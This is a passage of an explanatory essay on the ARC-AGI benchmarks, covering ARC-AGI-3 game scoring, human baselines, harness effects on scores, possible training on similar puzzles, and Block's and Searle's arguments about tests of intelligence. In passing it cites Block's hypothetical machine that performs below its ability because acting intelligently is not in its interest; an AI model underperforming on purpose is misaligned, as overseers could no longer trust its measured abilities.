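- **Exploration** is finding things out by acting. The player has to press keys and approach objects to see what happens.
- **Modeling** is turning these observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Liu and colleagues describe a player who noticed that an enemy was following the path the player had taken.
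- **Goal-setting** is working out what to aim for. One player guessed that the green square at the end of the maze was the goal and headed for it before anything had confirmed this.
- **Planning and execution** is choosing a series of moves and correcting it when something goes wrong. The player who noticed the following enemy planned to lead it on a detour.

People mix these abilities rather than using them one after another. Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify players' moves, and it classified 47% as pursuing a goal, 9% as gathering information and 28% as doing both. A single researcher checked 30 of the classifications and found no errors.

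Every game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that plays them. The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones, and the designers checked that a player who acts at random would almost never complete them. They also tested whether each game was really new. If a single program could play two games and was at most half the combined length of separate programs for each, the games were probably too similar. This check applies an idea similar to Chollet's, which is to measure knowledge by program length.

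The games are still much simpler than most things people learn. ARC Prize acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games have fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, unlike the real world.

### How the games are scored

ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs with the number a person needed. For each completed level, the formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* report is

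level score = (human baseline moves ÷ system's moves)²

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 moves and the system takes 40. The score is (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. Without the square, it would be 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous for a system that needed twice as many moves. A system that takes 100 moves scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there because the limit is five times the human baseline.

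A system that needs fewer moves than the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, which can offset a lower score on another level. ARC Prize's scoring rules cap the level score at 115%. The text of the technical report gives the same cap, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Levels the system doesn't complete count as zero. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system can't make up for unfinished later levels by being very fast on the early ones. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores, with a maximum of 100%.

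Very different performances can produce similar scores. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A system that completes all six levels but takes twice as many moves as a human gets 25%. A system that matches the human number of moves but gets stuck after level 3 gets 6 ÷ 21, or about 29%. The first system scores lower even though it has worked out the whole game and the second has worked out only half of it. A middling score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many levels the system completed.

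The foundation says that counting moves combines several kinds of efficiency, including data, time, computing and risk. This is reasonable for data and risk, since each move reveals something and may go wrong. It is much less convincing for computing, because the count leaves out reasoning between moves. A system can think for an hour, or simulate thousands of possibilities, before it makes a move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore shows the cost of each result alongside the score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

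### The human baseline

The foundation hired members of the public to play each game once at a test center in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it by number of moves, fewest first, and uses the median result as the baseline. If the number of players is even, it uses the middle result with more moves, so the baseline is the third-best result when either four or five people finish. Until 14 April 2026, the baseline was the second-best result (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old rule, one unlucky early choice could decide a player's score. The new rule raised scores by about half a percentage point.

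People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. In the game *BP35*, only two of 14 people completed all nine levels, so under the median rule the baseline for the last level is the slower player's result. To match the human baseline throughout the benchmark, an AI must play every level as efficiently as a typical person who completed it, which is considerably better than a typical person plays.

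### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means that for each game, at least two of the about ten people who tried it beat every level. The two people could be different for each game. The claim doesn't mean that anyone beat all 135 games, or that an average person would.

ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts by human players, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game, *R11L*, beat it. ARC Prize says the hidden games are harder than the public ones.

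The 42% probably understates what people can do. Players had one attempt at each game and at most 30 minutes, and could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. Half the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Many of these players gave up, and some might have succeeded if they had continued.

Requiring only two winners also lets in some games that are very hard for people. If only one person in ten could beat a game, a panel of ten would include at least two winners about 26% of the time. The designers could also revise a game that failed and test it again.

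momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI systems at the launch "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The accusation goes too far, because the foundation published the rule and a game that two untrained people can beat is clearly within human ability. But the objection to the comparison is sound. The human figure pools the best results of many people, while each AI system has to play all the games itself.

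The 98% human score usually given for ARC-AGI-1 comes from one person who tried all 100 hidden tasks. LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public tasks. With three tries per task, the workers averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the evaluation tasks. Each worker saw only a few tasks, and about ten or twelve workers tried each one. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one worker found the answer.

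For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 people and again reported that humans could solve 100%. A task qualified if at least two people each solved it within two tries. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, and for those, one correct grid was enough at this stage. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another LessWrong post, estimates from a chart in the technical paper that the average person solved 53% or less of the tasks used to test commercial AI models. This estimate is rough, but it is more useful than the 100% figure for comparing one AI system with one person.

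| Benchmark | Headline human score | What the score means | Results for ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's result on 100 hidden tasks | 76% and 64% on the two public sets |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each task, or part of it | About 53% or less on the semi-private set (estimate) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people beat each game | 42% of attempts at the public games |

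The ARC-AGI-2 testers also reported their occupation, education in mathematics and experience with programming and puzzles. None of these was clearly related to their results. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks test general problem-solving rather than specialized knowledge. The finding gives that claim some support, though self-reported experience is a crude measure.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

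A task can test learning only if it is new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise, the developers could solve it themselves and build the answer into the system. ARC Prize therefore divides each benchmark into sets with different levels of secrecy.

Anyone can see and practise on the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize uses it to test commercial models. This means sending the tasks to the developers' computers, which creates a small risk of leaks. The private set is for competitions, and ARC Prize gives it to very few partners.

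| Benchmark | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Keeping tasks secret doesn't protect them forever. Four competitions used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and entrants received about 10,000 scores in total. Each score revealed very little, but by keeping only the changes that raised their score, entrants could adapt their programs to tasks they had never seen. The semi-private set was added in 2024.

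In ARC-AGI-2, the designers matched the evaluation sets so that people found them equally hard, within one percentage point, which made a public score a fair guide to a private one. For ARC-AGI-3, they made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules, so that practice on the public games would help less.

Official ARC-AGI-3 results for commercial models therefore come from the semi-private games. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

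## Why did ARC-AGI scores rise so fast?

AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, most of the rise came after developers built models that reason at length before they answer, though training on similar puzzles probably helped. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the models improved too, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and stores its notes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

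### The record from 2024 to 2026

The July 2026 scores for Claude Opus 5 in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The December 2026 scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an article on a small news site, so they deserve some caution.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best system of any kind | About 34% | – |
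| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview version) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | – |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition entry | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
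| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, competition entry | 91.25% | – |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | About $10,000 |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |
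| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, Standard harness | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Standard harness | 70.3% | – |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter | 100% | – |

The ARC-AGI-3 costs are totals for a whole set of games. Astra's two runs on the 55 semi-private games cost about $475 and $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Competition entries played the private set and commercial models played the semi-private set, so a gap of a point or two between their scores means little.

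The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave different figures for the March launch, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third at 0.25%. Opus 4.6 took the lead after ARC Prize changed the human baseline in April.

### Reasoning before answering

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at around 34%, according to Chollet and colleagues. Larger models contained more knowledge, but they still generated each answer in a single attempt, cell by cell, and had no way to detect a wrong first guess about the rule.

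Reasoning models such as o3 write out long private reasoning before answering. On a grid task, the model can propose a rule, find that it fits the first example but not the second, and try another. Developers train this behavior by rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct answer, which works well for puzzles because software can check them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is good evidence that the reasoning mattered more than the models' size.

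At first, raising scores took a lot of computing. The preview version of o3 needed about 172 times as much computing to raise its score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

Entrants in the ARC Prize competitions had to find a cheaper method. Their programs run without internet access on Kaggle, the website that hosts the contests, so they can't call a commercial model. In 2024, the leading teams used test-time training. For each task, the program makes many variants of the few examples by rotating the grids and swapping colors, then briefly trains a small model on them before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The team that scored 55.5% didn't publish its program, so the first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%.

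### Writing programs and improving them

A system can also write the rule as a short computer program. This lets software run the program on the examples and check whether it reproduces them exactly. The early competition entries found such programs by brute-force search. In newer systems, a language model writes a program and uses the errors in its output to revise it until the output is right.

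ARC Prize calls this kind of procedure a refinement loop and described 2025 as the year of the refinement loop. In one of that year's prize-winning papers, a language model evolved programs over many rounds, and these solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. In the first-prize paper, a tiny neural network refines the answer itself, drafting an output grid and then repeatedly improving it. The network has only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

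Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks don't require a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for the shortest rule that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the winning entry of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Search alone therefore doesn't come close to explaining scores above 90%, but it solves some tasks that a neural network misses.

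### Practice on similar puzzles

NVARC also relied on practice. Its developers generated artificial puzzles, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on them, and added test-time training.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how much practice on ARC tasks can raise a score. The company trained a model with 75 million parameters from scratch, using only ARC data. Training the model and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks with two tries each, while online workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues solved 64% of these tasks with three tries. Cognizant's model can't hold a conversation or do anything else, so a score in the human range on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of a system's other abilities. The same model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

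It is harder to tell how much practice the big commercial models have had. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could give a model this practice. An existing model invents new puzzles and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the next model on the reasoning behind the accepted solutions, then repeats the process, possibly with millions of puzzles. The hidden tasks then resemble puzzles used in training, even though the tasks themselves have stayed secret.

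The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence is one line of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The benchmark's data files represent each color as a number, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt gave the model the numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or the colors, yet the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

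This shows that Gemini had seen ARC data, which isn't surprising, because hundreds of public tasks have been online since 2019. It doesn't show that anyone trained it on millions of imitation tasks. But since such training is easy and would raise the score, we can't tell from a 90% score on ARC-AGI-2 how much Gemini reasoned about something new. Faisal reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with systems they had built for the purpose, so preparation can evidently get a system that far.

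### The slow start on the games

In the spring of 2026, models that did well on the grid puzzles did very poorly in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why.

Most often, the models identified what a single action did but failed to combine their observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that to copy a target picture, it had to rotate the container correctly before pouring.

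The models also mistook the games for old ones they knew from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then made moves based on the wrong rules. Human players draw such analogies too, but they can drop one that doesn't work.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8, followed by 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and beat five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated some games into algebra, including equations for reflections.

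ARC Prize saw a more developed form of the same habit in Astra. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its next moves. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two moving parts. Astra was turning separate observations into a rule it could plan with, which Opus 4.7 had not done.

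### What the two harnesses do

A language model remembers nothing between requests, so in a game that takes hundreds of moves, the harness decides what it still knows on the next turn. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, each turn goes as follows:

1. The software sends the model the current board as a grid of symbols.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that can include notes and ends with an action.
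3. The software carries out the action and keeps the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the stored conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the software drops the oldest messages.

The limit in the last step comes from OpenAI's July 2026 description of the harness. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation can hold at most 42 boards. The model loses anything it learned earlier unless it keeps copying it into its newer replies.

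The Provider Adapter harness changes steps 3 and 4. The private reasoning stays in the conversation, although ARC Prize can't read it. When the conversation gets too long, the developer's own software summarizes it (compaction) instead of dropping the oldest part.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the experiment that drew attention to these differences. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. They watched it play and found that it spent a long time on every move because it had to work out the game again each turn. They then turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI already used in its own products. With these settings, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. It also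 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and it used the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games, so the two scores don't show which model was better. The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol under different settings is much more convincing, because nothing else changed.

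ARC Prize then ran its own tests of Astra on the semi-private games and found an even larger effect. The developer can set how much the model reasons before it replies, and ARC Prize tried every setting with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard harness | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
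| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and mostly rose with more reasoning. More reasoning also tended to reduce the total cost of a run, presumably because understanding a game leads to fewer wasted turns.

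The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the Provider Adapter added more than 60 points even at the "none" setting. If that setting switches off private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, so compaction would have to account for most of the gain. A usable memory of earlier moves may matter as much as retained reasoning, which gets much of the attention in this dispute.

### A harness that scored 97.1% and 0%

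Both official harnesses leave the strategy to the model, but a custom harness can supply some of it. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. In a variant of the game *TR87*, the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In *BP35*, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the format didn't cause the model's low official scores, since the model could evidently read the boards and enter moves. It also concludes that scores achieved with a harness built around known games are little evidence of progress toward general intelligence, because such a harness doesn't carry over to new games.

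The first conclusion is sound, but the second is weaker. The Decoder describes *TR87*, the game with the high score, as known and the other game as unfamiliar. But the technical report lists *LS20*, *FT09* and *VC33* as the games the researchers worked with, and says they had no access to the rest of the public set. If *TR87* was also new to them, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. Two games are too few to show how well it generalizes.

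Later events also support the Duke researchers' idea. The technical report predicted that commercial products would absorb the best ideas from custom harnesses, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who helped develop the Duke harness, and her co-authors won the 2026 paper prize for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

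Outsiders have also reported very high scores with general-purpose harnesses. *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026) reports wins in 18 of the 25 public games and mentions another project that scored 96.2% on them with Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for a software kit for building AI agents. These results are self-reported, and scores on public games are weak evidence because anyone can study the games beforehand.

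### Which harness is fair to people?

The best argument for the Standard harness is that it treats every model the same. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions, since the harness supplies all the information the games require and the model only has to decide what to write down. The human testers had no special help either, and worked without instructions, a notepad or programming tools.

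The Provider Adapter is the fairer basis for comparing a model with a person because it restores an ability every human player had, which was to remember what they had been thinking ten seconds earlier without writing it down. A human test equivalent to the Standard harness would wipe the player's memory after every move and leave only their notes and recent screenshots, and few people would do well under those conditions.

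It is a worse basis for comparing models. Chollet rules out harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Decoder reports that he concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are public. Another problem is that nobody outside the company can see what its software does to the conversation.

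The choice between the Standard harness and a provider adapter can also change which company appears to be ahead. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter. When several models score between 97% and 100%, the benchmark can hardly rank them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, which seems right.

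Even with the Standard harness, Astra probably does better than an ordinary person. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on harder games. Ordinary first-time players beat only 42% of the public games they attempted, so Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90% can't be true of them.

### Fewer moves than people

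At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human parity in action efficiency. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep trailing people on this measure, because even a system that won a game might need many more moves to explore it.

This weakens the suspicion that the high scores come from trial and error. A system that tried things at random would use up its moves long before reaching the later levels. ARC Prize reports that leading models now tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

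The comparison still somewhat favors Astra. The testers earned nothing extra for saving moves, so they had little reason to avoid pressing a key just to see what it did. They also had a time limit, while Astra could reason before each move for as long as its settings allowed. The score shows that Astra needs less experience of a game than people do, but it doesn't show whether Astra needs less thought, because it doesn't count that reasoning.

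In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For *TU93*, the maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to navigate, another to fight and a third to predict the patrols, and it checked their predictions against the board. This shows what the model can do with tools, but ARC Prize doesn't treat it as a fair comparison with testers who had none.

### Small models in the competition

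The ARC-AGI-3 competition offers a different kind of evidence, because ARC Prize shares its private games with very few partners and the entries can't use commercial models. In a trial competition in summer 2025, with only three hidden games, the winner scored 12.58%. Its program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those first. The runner-up's program mapped the situations it had reached and scored 6.71%. Both programs relied on exploring widely until they found a winning combination by chance.

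The leading entry of June 2026, from the team Tufa Labs, worked very differently. According to ARC Prize, it used a free model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, which played each game by writing and running Python code. The model could look at the board as a picture or as text and zoom in on parts of it. The team found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that most of the improvement came from better models and from letting the model see the board.

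Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with 72.56%. Its system, which had to run offline on the competition's hardware, scored higher than Astra's first result with the Standard harness. But the team had spent months preparing it for these games, whereas the official tests are meant for models without such preparation. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### Did the models practise for the games?

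Nobody could have learned the answers to the hidden games by memorizing the public ones, because most of the hidden games use different rules. One of the June prizewinners noticed that success on the public games poorly predicted success on the hidden ones. The semi-private set could have leaked, but there is no evidence that it did. Offline programs also succeeded on the private games, which makes a leak less necessary to explain the rise in scores.

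A more serious possibility is that Opus 5 was trained on games of the same general kind. According to The Decoder, it was the first Anthropic model whose development began after the format became public. A developer could build hundreds of similar games and reward a model for exploring them well. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

Guanghan Ning's private puzzle-game benchmark, Witness, gives some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move in a puzzle with common rules, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used, and a result in one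 game may be chance.

Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. If practice explains its 99.9% score, that practice must have been broad enough to cover 55 games with many different rules. Practising a skill is then hard to distinguish from learning a general one. Testing Astra on new games in an unfamiliar format would be more informative than studying these scores further.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

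A system can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule its designer had in mind. Suppose the intended rule is to keep only the largest object, and in every example the largest object is also the only blue one. A system that keeps whatever is blue will still solve the puzzle if the same is true of the test grid.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues looked for such shortcuts with ConceptARC, a collection of simpler grid puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside" or "above and below". In 2023, they found that GPT-4 solved 33% of the puzzles, compared with 91% for people. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also asked newer models, including o3, to state the rules they had used. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial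 features much more often than people's did. When the grids were given as images, the models gave far fewer correct answers, although many of the rules they stated were right.

The rule a model states may differ from what it did, and all these models are now old. But the finding is a good reason to distrust a high score on the grid puzzles, where a single correct output is enough.

Shortcuts are much less likely to keep working in ARC-AGI-3. A wrong rule leads to moves that don't have the expected effect, and later levels combine the earlier rules in new ways. A player that had learned to go for blue objects would get stuck as soon as the goal was red. To complete six or more levels with fewer moves than people need, a system must predict the game's behavior quite accurately. Its rules could still differ from a person's, and nobody seems to have compared them systematically. The notes Astra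 wrote with the Standard harness would be a good starting point for that comparison, since its reasoning with the Provider Adapter is hidden.

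## Would success on either test show general intelligence?

Success on a demanding Turing test or on ARC-AGI-3 would be evidence of general intelligence, but not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily a system without general intelligence could get the same result. Such a system could get through a five-minute chat fairly easily, but a week with expert judges would probably be much harder. In 2026 this became a public dispute, because several people announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for general intelligence in a machine) had arrived.

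### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

Passing a test is necessary for general intelligence if every system that has general intelligence would pass, and sufficient if every system that passes has general intelligence. Passing can also be evidence of general intelligence without being necessary or sufficient for it. A fever, for example, is evidence of flu, although some flu patients have no fever and many people with a fever don't have flu.

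A system can have general intelligence without passing a Turing test. The human foils in San Diego lost 73% of their five-minute games against GPT-4.5, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. A witness may also be able to pass but unwilling to. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of a machine that believes acting intelligently isn't in its interest. A more ordinary example is a chatbot that fails because its developer told it to admit to being an AI.

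It is more plausible that a system with general intelligence would have to succeed on ARC-AGI-3. The games require little knowledge and don't reward resemblance to a person, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them even with the Standard harness. But ordinary players beat only 42% of the public games they attempted, so losing some games can't disqualify a machine unless it also disqualifies most people. The best models scored below 1% in the spring of 2026, which is much harder to reconcile with general intelligence.

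### A machine that looks up every reply

Block wanted to show that passing a Turing test isn't sufficient for intelligence, and he began by strengthening the view he was attacking. Judges might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one like ELIZA, so he removed them from the definition and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Because this definition requires only the capacity, people who are paralyzed or choose to play dumb still count as intelligent.

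He then described a machine that meets this definition without thinking. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In Block's example, a huge team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one side's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but it only matches text. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

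How a performance comes about is already part of what we mean by intelligence, so taking it into account doesn't change the word's meaning, even though we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block argues for this with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Spectators who took Jones for a genius would change their minds when they learned his method, although his moves would be the same.

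Another objection is that nobody could build a machine with such a long list. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. The list would then contain (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

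Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because a single conceivable exception refutes a definition of intelligence. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and store shared openings only once, in a branching tree. It might also need only to perform as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and complain about the test. But he concedes that these changes only postpone the explosion in size.

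His reply succeeds against a definition, but it has much less force against using a Turing test as evidence, because then we want to know about systems that somebody can build. In the specimen five-day protocol, a judge and a witness exchange about 500 messages. Even with one 20-word sentence per message, a complete list would have 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion parameters, which fit in less than a terabyte. A model of that size can memorize many passages, but it can't hold a prepared reply for every turn a conversation might take, so it has to produce most of its replies from more general patterns.

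Defenders of the Turing test could add to their definition a requirement that a system manage without an exponentially growing list of stored answers. Block points out that this would concede that a system's inner workings matter. The concession seems worth making, since anyone who infers intelligence from a score should care how the system got it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects the concession and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

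Block's lookup machine is impossible to build for conversation, but ARC Prize has built a small one for its 25 public games. The program scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. One stored list of moves per game is enough because nothing in the games happens by chance. It would not be enough in a Turing test, where the judge can change direction after any reply. The program would also be useless on a hidden game.

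### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with no knowledge of Chinese. People hand him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story. He becomes so skilled at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

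Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, and Schank's program could draw similar conclusions. Searle had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, but he denied that they literally understand stories, because the computer has nothing that he doesn't have in the room.

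A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. This isn't decisive, because his opponents can say that the memorized system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle finds that absurd, and objects that their only reason for believing it is that the system gives good answers. But his confidence that the memorized system doesn't understand Chinese depends on the same intuition as the original thought experiment.

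Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding and has little bearing on ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his 1999 restatement, in which the person in the room passes the Turing test. The room can do everything with Chinese text that a Chinese speaker can. If general intelligence is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, such a room could have it whether or not anything in it understands Chinese.

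Searle applies the same argument to ELIZA and to any other computer simulation of the mind. No test result could count against his position, because he would make the same objection to a system that won 20% of its games and to one that fooled experts for a month. He would ask whether the machine has the same causal powers as a brain. Block is more open to evidence, and allows that people may one day build a machine with its own intelligence, probably by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

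### How much a result should count

If a test result is only evidence, we need some way to say how strong it is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the system has general intelligence ÷ chance of the result if it doesn't

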